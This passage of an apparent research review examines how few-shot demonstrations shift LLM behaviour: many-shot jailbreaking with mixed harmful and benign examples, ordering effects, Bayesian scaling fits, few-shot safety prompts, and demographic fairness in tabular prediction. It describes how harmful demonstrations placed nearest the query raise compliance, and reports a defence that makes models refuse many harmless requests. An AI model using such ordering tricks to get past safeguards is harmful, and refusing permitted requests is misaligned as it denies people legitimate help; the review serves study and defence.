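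In the workshop paper *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmful demonstrations with benign ones, in which the user asks for something harmless and the assistant helps. The assistant complies in both kinds, so a model that learns only that the assistant complies should treat them alike.

The experiments used four open-weight safety-trained models and 1,404 harmful queries from three public benchmarks. Each query ran twice with different randomly chosen demonstrations, giving 2,808 answers for each mixture of demonstrations. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns in the conversation, with the benign ones first unless the experiment varied the order.

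A classifier called WildGuard labeled refusals, and every other answer counted as compliance. The compliance rate therefore doesn't measure how harmful the answers were, since a vague or useless reply counts the same as a dangerous one. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33.8% of the queries without any demonstrations, so many of them are requests that this model answers anyway.

### Three hypotheses and their tests

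Let $N_h$ be the number of harmful demonstrations and $N_b$ the number of benign ones. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses:

- **Total count:** only $N_b + N_h$ matters, because the model learns a general rule that the assistant complies.
- **Harmful count:** only $N_h$ matters. The model already helps with harmless requests, so benign demonstrations tell it nothing new.
- **Joint count:** both numbers matter. Benign demonstrations may raise compliance with harmful queries (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

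To test the total-count hypothesis, the researchers fixed the number of demonstrations at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the harmful share from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. If only the total mattered, compliance would stay flat as the harmful share changed. A chi-squared test, which checks whether rates differ by more than chance, rejected flat compliance at every prompt length for Llama, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share.

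The result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is less clear, because its compliance rate hardly moved. There were significant differences at four of the six lengths when the benign demonstrations were general chat, but at none when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, which match the harmful demonstrations most closely in style and length. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish the two kinds of demonstration, but the evidence for GPT-OSS is weak.

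To choose between the other two hypotheses, they held $N_h$ at 8, 16 or 32, varied $N_b$, and fitted a logistic regression to the answers:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1 \log(N_h+1) + b_2 \log(N_b+1)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model complies, and $P/(1-P)$ is the odds of compliance. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, $b_2$ is zero and benign demonstrations have no effect. A positive $b_2$ means amplification and a negative one means dilution. With natural logarithms, adding $N_b$ benign demonstrations to a prompt with none multiplies the odds by $(N_b+1)^{b_2}$. For Gemma, $b_2$ is −0.201, so 31 benign demonstrations multiply the odds by $32^{-0.201}$, or about 0.50. This would lower a compliance rate of one half to about one third.

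| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $b_2$ | p-value | Change in odds from 31 benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | below 0.001 | −50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | below 0.001 | −46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.11 | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 0.011 | +12% |

Gemma and Llama show clear dilution. OLMo's result is compatible with the harmful-count hypothesis. GPT-OSS shows amplification, but the effect is tiny. At a compliance rate of about 10%, a 12% rise in the odds adds roughly one percentage point. The regression includes about 42,000 answers, so even small differences become statistically significant.

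Diluting harmful demonstrations with enough other demonstrations can cancel their effect. When 16 of the 64 demonstrations in a prompt were harmful, Llama's compliance rate was 10.5 points lower than with no demonstrations. It was 7 points higher than with no demonstrations when 32 were harmful, and 17 points higher when 48 were.

Dai and Patel suggest that benign examples cue Llama and Gemma to act as helpful and harmless assistants. That is plausible, but adding benign examples also lengthens the prompt, and the experiment has no control that adds the same amount of neutral text. Dai and Patel repeated the total-count test with two other sets of benign demonstrations, the harmless rewrites and a set of harmless requests that sound risky. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance still rose with the harmful share, so differences in length or topic don't explain that result. But the regression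 used only general chat, so the dilution effect hasn't been tested with the other two sets.

### The effect of training stage

OLMo's developers publish the model at several stages of its training, so researchers can see when its response to benign demonstrations changes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour the better response in each pair. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

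| Stage of OLMo-3.1-32B | $b_2$ | p-value | Change in odds from 31 benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | below 0.001 | +38% |
| After DPO | −0.011 | 0.13 | −4% |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.012 | 0.11 | −4% |

After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples of helpfulness made the model more willing to answer harmful queries, but this effect was no longer detectable after DPO. Reinforcement learning lowered the overall compliance rate further but left $b_2$ almost unchanged.

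One training run can't establish that preference optimisation is "the critical training stage", as Dai and Patel call it in their abstract. The change could come from the DPO method or from the particular examples that OLMo's developers used at that stage. Training another copy on the same preferred responses by imitation alone would help separate the two. The comparison also doesn't explain why Gemma and Llama show dilution while the finished OLMo shows no effect. Dai and Patel did not test base models, so they can't tell whether the amplification came from supervised fine-tuning or was already present after pretraining.

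### Harmful examples near the query

Dai and Patel also tested five orderings of 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Moving the harmful ones from first to last raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS, compliance varied by only a point or two. The pattern in the other three models resembles the recency bias that other researchers found in classification.

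The results were nearly the same whether the harmful demonstrations came first, with 32 benign ones after them, or in the middle, with 16 after them. So compliance seems to depend on whether the demonstrations nearest the query are harmful, not on how far back the harmful ones are. When only a quarter of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of queries if the harmful ones came last and 22–32% otherwise. It complied with 22.4% when given no demonstrations, so in some arrangements the harmful ones had almost no effect.

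Gemma was an exception to this pattern when three quarters of the demonstrations were harmful. It complied slightly more often with alternating examples (72.5%) than with the harmful ones last (68.3%). Alternating 48 harmful examples with 16 benign ones uses up the benign ones early, so the alternating order also ends with a long run of harmful examples.

In the experiment behind the regression, the benign demonstrations always came first, farthest from the query. Recency therefore can't explain why they reduced compliance in Gemma and Llama, and they might have reduced it more if they had come later.

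### Copying the format but still refusing

A model can copy the style of the demonstrations without becoming more willing to comply. To measure the two effects separately, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same short opening, either a neutral label or a phrase expressing willingness to help. They then counted how often the models copied this opening.

With equal numbers of benign and harmful demonstrations, Llama used the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and the willing phrase in 51.5%. Many of its refusals therefore opened with an offer of help. Gemma used the willing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals.

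Llama's behaviour is good evidence that a model can copy a format without complying. When a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, it copied the neutral label most of the time, even though it complied less often than it did without demonstrations. Counting copied formats would therefore badly overstate how much of the harmful behaviour it had adopted.

Dai and Patel infer that a decision to refuse overrides everything else Gemma has learned from the prompt. A simpler possibility is that Gemma has a standard refusal, which leaves no room for another opening. GPT-OSS has one, and it rarely copies either opening. The two behaviours also aren't fully independent, because using the willing phrase in the demonstrations raised compliance rates in Llama and OLMo and lowered them in Gemma.

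### Demonstrations as evidence for a hidden behaviour

On the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, demonstrations are evidence about which task the model should do. Two groups have turned this into formulas for how behaviour changes as examples accumulate. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the prompt as a contest between possible behaviours. With two of them, "answer harmful requests" and "refuse them", the probability of another compliant answer after $n$ compliant demonstrations is

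$$p_n = \frac{\rho\,P^{Kn+1} + (1-\rho)\,Q^{Kn+1}}{\rho\,P^{Kn} + (1-\rho)\,Q^{Kn}}$$

where $\rho$ is the prior, the weight on the answering behaviour before any demonstrations. $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the answering and refusing behaviours give to each demonstrated answer, and $K$ measures how much the model learns from one example.

Suppose $P$ is 0.9, $Q$ is 0.3 and $K$ is 1. Each demonstration then triples the odds of the answering behaviour. If that behaviour's prior is 1%, its odds start at 1 to 99 and reach about 66 to 1 after eight demonstrations. Safety training that cuts the prior to 0.1% only delays this change by about two demonstrations. Training would have to alter $P$, $Q$ or $K$ to prevent it altogether.

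Arora and colleagues think ordinary safety training fails to do this. They fitted their formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using requests for harmful content and questions about undesirable personality traits. The instruction-tuned version had a lower prior for these behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the fitted weight on them still approached its maximum.

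That conclusion depends on the Bayesian formula being right, but three alternatives with no prior to interpret did about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the alternatives. The Bayesian formula predicted best when Arora and colleagues fitted the formulas to the first 5% of each curve and tested them on the rest, but they ran this test only on small models trained on synthetic data. They say they haven't shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

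Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, work with the log-odds directly. Their model also covers activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $m$ is the steering strength. The constants $\gamma$ and $a$ set how much the demonstrations and the steering contribute, respectively, and $\alpha$ makes each extra demonstration count for less than the one before.

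Without steering, suppose $b$ is −4, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The probability of the behaviour is 2% with no demonstrations, 12% with four, 50% with 16 and 98% with 64. The formula thus predicts a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau. It also predicts that steering shifts this curve without changing its shape, and that the behaviour becomes more likely than not at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

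Bigelow and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no answers that matched a persona, such as a narcissist. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, and at 0.97 with the observed crossover points. The fit was similar on a sentiment task with permuted labels. The formula therefore describes the curve well, but the left-out data came from the same personas as the rest, so these results don't show that it can predict a new behaviour in advance.

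### What mixed examples add to the evidence account

In both sets of experiments, all the demonstrations in a prompt supported the same behaviour. Dai and Patel's mixtures are a harder test. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a demonstration counts against a behaviour only if the demonstrated answer conflicts with it. A helpful answer to a harmless request is consistent with both refusing harmful requests and answering them, so benign demonstrations should provide no evidence and $b_2$ should be zero. This prediction fits the finished OLMo but not Gemma or Llama.

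The account could explain dilution if models also learn from the requests. Harmless requests are typical of conversations with an ordinary assistant, so a run of them may favour the ordinary assistant over one that answers anything. But to explain why benign demonstrations raised compliance in the early OLMo checkpoint, the account would need a different set of hidden behaviours, perhaps including a general "do what the user asks". Because the account can fit either result by changing its list of behaviours afterwards, it didn't predict either.

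The order effect contradicts both formulas more directly. They depend on the number of demonstrations but not their order, so rearranging the same 64 examples should have no effect. In Gemma, rearranging them changed compliance by 35 points. Giving later examples more weight would fix the formulas, but neither group's published version does this.

The OLMo comparison also counts against the idea that safety training changes only the prior. A change in the prior would move the constant $b_0$ without changing the effect of each benign demonstration, but DPO reduced that effect from +0.092 to about zero. Similarly, in Arora and colleagues' synthetic experiments, small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly shifted the prior, whereas DPO also changed the probabilities that the model gave to examples of each task, including the task it was supposed to favour. Their claim about the prior may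 therefore hold for only some kinds of training.

### Adding examples to a safety prompt

Developers often rely on a system prompt that tells the model to be safe, and may add demonstrations to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, published in February, tested two such prompts. A role prompt described the model as a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt told it that its task was to give safe responses. They added either three ordinary questions with answers or three refusals of harmful requests, then tested the models on 520 harmful requests, each in six jailbreak versions. The table gives the share of safe responses with each prompt alone, in percent, and the change in points after adding demonstrations:

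| Model | Role prompt alone | + ordinary answers | + refusals | Task prompt alone | + ordinary answers | + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9 | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5 | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6 | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 90.8 | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
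| Average | 94.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 91.1 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

Wang and colleagues found that demonstrations weaken task prompts on average. They also conclude that demonstrations strengthen role prompts, but their averages don't support this. They report a gain of about two points for role prompts, but this leaves out the reasoning model, which their averages for task prompts include. With all five models, the gain disappears. Across all four of their benchmarks, the average change for role prompts was also slightly negative, at −0.6 points with ordinary answers and −0.9 with refusals.

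Their explanation is that demonstrations reinforce the assistant's role but draw attention away from a task instruction. The mathematical argument for lost attention depends only on how much text the demonstrations add, so it should apply equally to a role prompt in the same position. They did not measure attention, and they tested only one wording of each kind of prompt, so the difference may come from the wording rather than from a general difference between roles and tasks.

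Under the evidence account, examples of refusal should make a model more likely to refuse, but they lowered the reasoning model's share of safe responses by 13 to 16 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives a jailbreak more chances to influence the model. That would explain a lower score overall, but not why examples of refusal lower it further. The result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and three demonstrations, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

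### Side effects of demonstrations that teach refusal

A prompt can make a model safer by making it refuse too many requests. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reviews 27 papers on methods that change a model's behaviour without training. Of these, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe answers or jailbreaks, and few checked for side effects such as refusing harmless requests.

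Si and colleagues then ran several of the methods on a common set of tests. One of them, Goal Prioritization, puts a safety policy in the prompt with two contrasting demonstrations, a helpful answer to a harmless request and a refusal of a harmful one. It also asks the model to check its priorities before it answers. These are the results without and with the method, in percent:

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Accuracy on social-bias questions (BBQ) | Accuracy on exam questions (MMLU) |
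|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5 → 99.0 | 9 → 38 | 86.7 → 47.0 | 55.6 → 32.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5 → 100 | 40 → 82 | 46.1 → 43.7 | 23.7 → 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 → 94.0 | 5 → 25 | 83.7 → 50.0 | 45.4 → 22.0 |

The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, so the method would cause fewer needless refusals in everyday use than in this test. Even so, the tradeoff is poor for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 3.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests but 20 points more of the harmless ones. Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose much more, because it had refused only two thirds of them without the method.

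Exam accuracy may have fallen because the prompt asks for a safety check before the answer, while the test expects the answer straight away. Lost knowledge probably isn't the cause, since the 22% score is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and Mistral and Llama 3.1 scored higher with the method on open-ended tasks graded by another model. The needless refusals are harder to attribute to the test format.

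These figures don't show how much the demonstrations contributed, because the method combines them with a policy and a safety check. Testing each part alone on both harmful and harmless requests would show this. The same test could also be used to evaluate Dai and Patel's suggestion that benign demonstrations might serve as a defence, since examples of helpfulness may cause fewer needless refusals than examples of refusing.

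## Unequal results for demographic groups

Demonstrations can also change how a model treats different groups of people. Research on this mostly concerns predictions about individuals, such as whether someone with a given job, age and education has a high income.

### Measuring the gap

Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the model predicts the favourable outcome for a person, and $Y=1$ that the person really has it. Let $A$ be the person's group, here 1 for men and 0 for women. Then

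$$\text{demographic parity difference} = \big|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)\big|$$

$$\text{equalized odds difference} = \max\big(|\text{TPR}_1 - \text{TPR}_0|,\; |\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_0|\big)$$

$$\text{base rate parity} = P(Y=1 \mid A=1) - P(Y=1 \mid A=0)$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the favourable outcome for whom the model predicts it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without that outcome for whom the model predicts it. Base rate parity does not depend on the model's predictions and can describe either the demonstrations or the test cases.

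Suppose a test has 100 men and 100 women, and the model predicts a high income for 58 of the men and 30 of the women. The demographic parity difference is 0.58 − 0.30 = 0.28. Suppose half of each group really has a high income, and the model is right about 45 of the 58 men and 28 of the 30 women. The true-positive rates are 45/50 = 0.90 for men and 28/50 = 0.56 for women, and the false-positive rates are 13/50 = 0.26 and 2/50 = 0.04. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the gaps in these two rates, 0.90 − 0.56 = 0.34.

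A model can have a low demographic parity difference and still be inaccurate for one group. If it correctly identifies the 50 high earners among 100 men but picks 50 of 100 women at random, it predicts a high income for half of each group, so the difference is zero. However, its predictions are correct for every man and for only about half of the women. The equalized odds difference reflects this gap, with a value of 0.50.

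A model that gives everyone the same answer scores zero on both measures. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), Gemma-2-2B scored zero on both when it predicted, without demonstrations, whether offenders would reoffend, but its accuracy was 50%. There is also no agreed threshold for calling a model unfair, as *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

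### Lopsided prompts in DecodingTrust

In the 2023 DecodingTrust tests, Wang and colleagues converted 1994 US census records from the Adult dataset into text and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The prompts had 32 demonstrations with a base rate parity of 0, 0.5 or 1. Base rate parity is the share of men with high incomes minus the share of women with high incomes, so at 1, every man in the prompt has a high income and no woman does. The 200 test cases had a base rate parity of 0, so a difference in true incomes could not explain any difference in predictions between men and women.

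| Base rate parity of the demonstrations | GPT-3.5, demographic parity difference | GPT-3.5, equalized odds difference | GPT-4, demographic parity difference | GPT-4, equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more imbalanced demonstrations make predictions less fair, but only the most imbalanced prompt made much difference. At a base rate parity of 0.5, the gaps were about the same as with balanced demonstrations and smaller than with no demonstrations. Balanced demonstrations did not eliminate the gap, but with 200 cases split evenly by sex, a gap of up to about 0.13 could arise by chance. GPT-4's gap of 0.28 is well above that range, but GPT-3.5's gap of 0.12 could be due to chance.

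In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the number of balanced demonstrations and used a test set with a base rate parity of 0.5. They report that 16 demonstrations cut the demographic parity difference from 0.46 to 0.25 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.71 to 0.38 for GPT-4. But the zero-shot figures seem to come from a different test set, in which every man had a high income and no woman did. With equal numbers of men and women, accuracy on such a set is (1 + difference)/2, which gives 73.0% for GPT-3.5 and 85.5% for GPT-4. The paper reports exactly these zero-shot accuracies, and the formula doesn't fit its few-shot results. The paper also gives GPT-3.5's zero-shot difference at a base rate parity of 0.5 as 0.31, which would make the improvement much smaller.

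### Bias without demonstrations

A gap in results between groups could come from associations the model learned in pretraining, or from demonstrations that give one group more favourable labels. It might also arise because the prompt contains too few examples of one group, or details that indirectly reveal a person's group. Zero-shot tests help isolate the effect of pretraining.

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, tested GPT-3.5 on three datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They compared zero-shot prompts with prompts that had 50 randomly chosen demonstrations, with either correct or flipped labels. COMPAS contains criminal records and a commercial algorithm's risk scores for offenders, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. In German Credit, the task is to predict whether bank customers are good credit risks. The disadvantaged group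 is women in Adult and German Credit, and African Americans in COMPAS.

| Dataset and prompt | Accuracy, disadvantaged group | Accuracy, other group | Demographic parity difference | Gap in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, zero-shot | 89.8% | 74.2% | 0.399 | 0.483 |
| Adult, correct labels | 89.9% | 78.1% | 0.257 | 0.271 |
| Adult, flipped labels | 68.2% | 61.4% | 0.148 | 0.037 |
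| COMPAS, zero-shot | 65.7% | 66.3% | 0.423 | 0.334 |
| COMPAS, correct labels | 63.3% | 64.2% | 0.252 | 0.214 |
| COMPAS, flipped labels | 48.2% | 41.2% | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| German Credit, zero-shot | 47.1% | 55.6% | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| German Credit, correct labels | 61.0% | 60.6% | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| German Credit, flipped labels | 61.4% | 55.9% | 0.057 | 0.170 |

The zero-shot results on Adult are good evidence that GPT-3.5 had its own bias. The published accuracies and prediction rates imply that about 13% of the women and 30% of the men in the test data had high incomes. A perfect model would therefore have a demographic parity difference of about 0.17, less than half of GPT-3.5's 0.399. The gap in true-positive rates was 0.483 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.123 for a small neural network trained on Adult.

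Judged by accuracy alone, GPT-3.5 did better for women than for men. It predicted a high income for only 6.5% of women, and because few women had one, its predictions were usually right. But it missed almost two thirds of the women who did have a high income.

On the German Credit dataset, GPT-3.5 classified about 98% of customers as good risks, so the small zero-shot gaps are weak evidence of how it treats men and women.

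Liu and colleagues also removed sex from the Adult records. This lowered the demographic parity difference from 0.399 to 0.287 and the gap in true-positive rates from 0.483 to 0.273, so the model had been using the stated sex. But the records still listed each person's family role, and "husband" or "wife" reveals sex just as clearly. Part of the remaining gaps may come from such clues, and part from real differences in men's and women's jobs and hours.

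Removing race from the COMPAS records lowered the demographic parity difference from 0.423 to 0.239. The records still contained the commercial risk score, which is known for bias against African Americans.

Having a model predict a person's group from their other details is one way to test how much those details reveal. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes prompts for doing this with sex and race removed. For models built to work on tables, *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) proposes removing the correlation between a person's group and the other features before making a prediction.

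### What flipped labels can show

Flipping the labels of the demonstrations reduced the gaps on Adult and COMPAS but widened them on German Credit, although Liu and colleagues say it minimised them on all three datasets. They take the reductions as further evidence that GPT-3.5 inherited its bias from pretraining, since the false labels seem to counteract it.

Flipping the labels also changes their balance in the prompt. Most people in the Adult dataset have low incomes, so most of the flipped demonstrations are labeled "greater than 50K", and majority-label bias would make the model predict high incomes more often for everyone. The published figures roughly match this. They imply that GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for about 40% of women when the labels were flipped, compared with 8% when they were correct. It correctly identified more of the high-income women mainly because it predicted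 high incomes far more often, and its accuracy for women fell by almost 22 points.

Flipping the labels also reverses the relationship between sex and income. If 13% of women and 30% of men have high incomes, then after flipping, 87% of women and 70% of men are labelled as having them. The base rate parity changes from about 0.17 to −0.17, so a model with no inherited bias could also shift towards women if it learned from the prompt. The zero-shot results are therefore better evidence of inherited bias. A cleaner flipped-label test would keep both the overall share of favourable labels and the base rate parity constant.

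On COMPAS, the flipped labels nearly closed the gap but made GPT-3.5 less accurate than guessing for both groups.

### Changing labels and groups in the prompt

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, varied the share of favourable labels in the demonstrations. For each test person, they chose similar people of the same sex as demonstrations and labelled them with the model's zero-shot predictions. They tried six shares of favourable labels for each sex, from 10% to 100%, which gave 36 combinations.

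On the Adult dataset, giving women's prompts a larger share of favourable labels made Llama 3 8B predict high incomes for women more often, and eventually more often than for men. With randomly chosen demonstrations and similar label shares, there was no clear trend. Label imbalance can cause a gap, but its effect may depend on how closely the demonstrations resemble the query. This could help explain why a base rate parity of 0.5 had so little effect in DecodingTrust, which seems to have used a fixed set of demonstrations for each condition.

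Cherepanova and colleagues measure fairness as a ratio, in which 1 means equality. The demographic parity ratio is the lower of the two groups' prediction rates divided by the higher, so the 30 women and 58 men above would give 0.52. The equalized odds ratio does the same for error rates. The table compares each model's zero-shot results with those from the best combination of label shares. The last two rows use New York state data from the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS), a more recent US census dataset.

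| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Demographic parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Adult | 83% → 80% | 0.36 → 0.93 | 0.43 → 0.68 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Adult | 79% → 76% | 0.51 → 0.91 | 0.57 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, Adult | 77% → 76% | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, ACS income | 76% → 76% | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.89 → 0.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, ACS income | 71% → 73% | 0.85 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.76 |

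Demographic parity improved with little loss of accuracy, but equalized odds got worse in three of these five cases. The results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test data to check which combinations met their parity target.

In *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, Hu, Liu and Du (2024) tested whether the groups in the prompt matter even when the labels are balanced. They gave GPT-3.5 demonstrations about women only, half of them with high incomes, and tested it on 512 records from the Adult dataset, balanced by sex and income. The demographic parity difference was 0.145. It rose to 0.188 when they changed the stated sex of half the women in the demonstrations to male, and to 0.227 when they changed it for all of them. In the reverse test, changing the stated sex of men to female lowered the difference from 0.203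 to 0.168.

Relabelling the women in the examples as men raised the predicted rate of high incomes from 50% to 55% for men and lowered it from 36% to 33% for women. The incomes and other details stayed the same, so the stated sex must have caused these changes. The model seems to have become more likely to predict a high income for whichever sex appeared in the examples, perhaps because half of the people in them had high incomes. However, Hu and colleagues ran this test with only one random sample of men and one of women, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

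### Does any selection rule win?

Hu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations should favour the minority group, which in their experiments means women. They tested two GPT-3.5 models, GPT-4 Turbo and two Claude 3 models on Adult and on a dataset about credit card clients in Taiwan, normally with eight demonstrations. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on Adult, these are the averages over five random samples:

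| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 0.223 | 0.320 |
| Half women, balanced incomes | 73.1% | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| All women, balanced incomes | 73.3% | 0.158 | 0.186 |
| All women, one income label | 72.3% | 0.156 | 0.191 |

Including demonstrations helped much more than restricting them to women. Across the five samples, the ranges of demographic parity difference overlapped, at 0.145 to 0.180 when all the demonstrations were of women and 0.164 to 0.176 when half were. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet contradict the general conclusion. Its demographic parity difference on Adult rose from 0.063 zero-shot to 0.109 with balanced demonstrations and 0.145 with women only, although its accuracy also rose, from 66.4% to 75.2%.

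Choosing particular examples had a larger effect. Hu and colleagues divided the training data into four groups by sex and income, and used clustering to find representative people in each. They then repeatedly drew sets of demonstrations from these people, scored them for accuracy and fairness on 60 labelled cases, and made the successful ones more likely to be drawn again. With the best eight women found this way as demonstrations, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 77.9% and a demographic parity difference of 0.066, compared with 74.8% and 0.152 for eight randomly chosen women. The search needs labelled data and repeated model runs, as does a search for a good ordering.

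In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023) found no consistently reliable rule for choosing the examples in a prompt. They tested 12 models on three text datasets. In Bias in Bios, models identify a person's occupation from their biography. In HateXplain, they judge whether a post is offensive, and the groups are the races that the posts target. In Twitter Sentiment, they judge whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the groups are tweets in African-American English and tweets in standard American English.

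They compared zero-shot prompts with five ways of choosing ten demonstrations:

- **Random:** any ten examples.
- **Similar:** the ten examples whose text is closest to the query's.
- **Diverse:** one example from the centre of each of ten clusters.
- **Same group:** random examples from the same group as the query.
- **Representative:** a balanced sample of the groups.

The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the models, followed by the largest gap between groups in true-positive rate, in percentage points:

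| Demonstrations | HateXplain | Bias in Bios | Twitter Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 / 13.4 | 38.8 / 5.2 | 39.6 / 3.4 |
| Random | 49.6 / 21.1 | 66.0 / 11.8 | 42.9 / 2.9 |
| Similar | 52.1 / 22.5 | 62.3 / 9.2 | 50.9 / 2.3 |
| Diverse | 46.3 / 22.7 | 66.1 / 11.6 | 43.9 / 3.3 |
| Same group | 49.2 / 20.0 | 65.8 / 10.8 | 43.2 / 5.4 |
| Representative | 50.6 / 17.8 | 64.4 / 10.4 | 43.0 / 3.2 |

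Of the five rules for choosing demonstrations, picking similar ones gave the smallest gap between demographic groups on two datasets. On HateXplain, it gave nearly the largest gap, and a representative sample did best. Aguirre and colleagues recommend similar demonstrations as the best compromise on average.

Zero-shot prompts had the smallest gaps on two datasets, but many of those models performed the task poorly. On HateXplain, the zero-shot average was almost the same as a random classifier's score of 45.2. The base model UL2 had no gap with same-group demonstrations, but its score of 44.4 was below random. In another test on Bias in Bios, stating each person's sex in the prompt raised Alpaca-13B's score from 2 to 80 but created a 19-point gap where there had been none.

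By comparison, a small model trained on HateXplain with a fairness penalty scored 73.2 with a gap of 13.1 points. No language model scored as high under any selection rule.

### Why the studies disagree

Hu and colleagues use the same women as demonstrations for every query, while the same-group rule of Aguirre and colleagues uses women for queries about women and men for queries about men. Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that the same-group rule would have done well on their task. GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes for 41% of men when the demonstrations were all male and for 36% of women when they were all female. Using each set for its own group would therefore leave a gap of only about 5 percentage points, smaller than the gap with either set alone.

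However, the same-group rule was one of the less successful ones for Aguirre and colleagues, and combining it with similarity often lowered performance drastically. Cherepanova and colleagues also chose similar people of the same sex and got much better results, but they set the share of favourable labels for each sex, which Aguirre and colleagues left to chance.

The data also differ. The tabular records state a person's sex, and Adult contains a large income difference between men and women. Biographies, posts and tweets give less direct clues, and the classes in Bias in Bios are occupations, none of which counts as a favourable outcome. Aguirre and colleagues therefore measure only gaps in true-positive rate, so a rule could do well on their measure and badly on demographic parity. Many of their models also performed near chance, which makes small gaps uninformative.

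These differences don't fully explain the disagreement, because results also vary between models on the same data, as they do with Claude 3 Sonnet. The evidence supports testing demonstrations for fairness on the specific model and task, but not a general rule for choosing them.

### Newer models, retrieval and dialect

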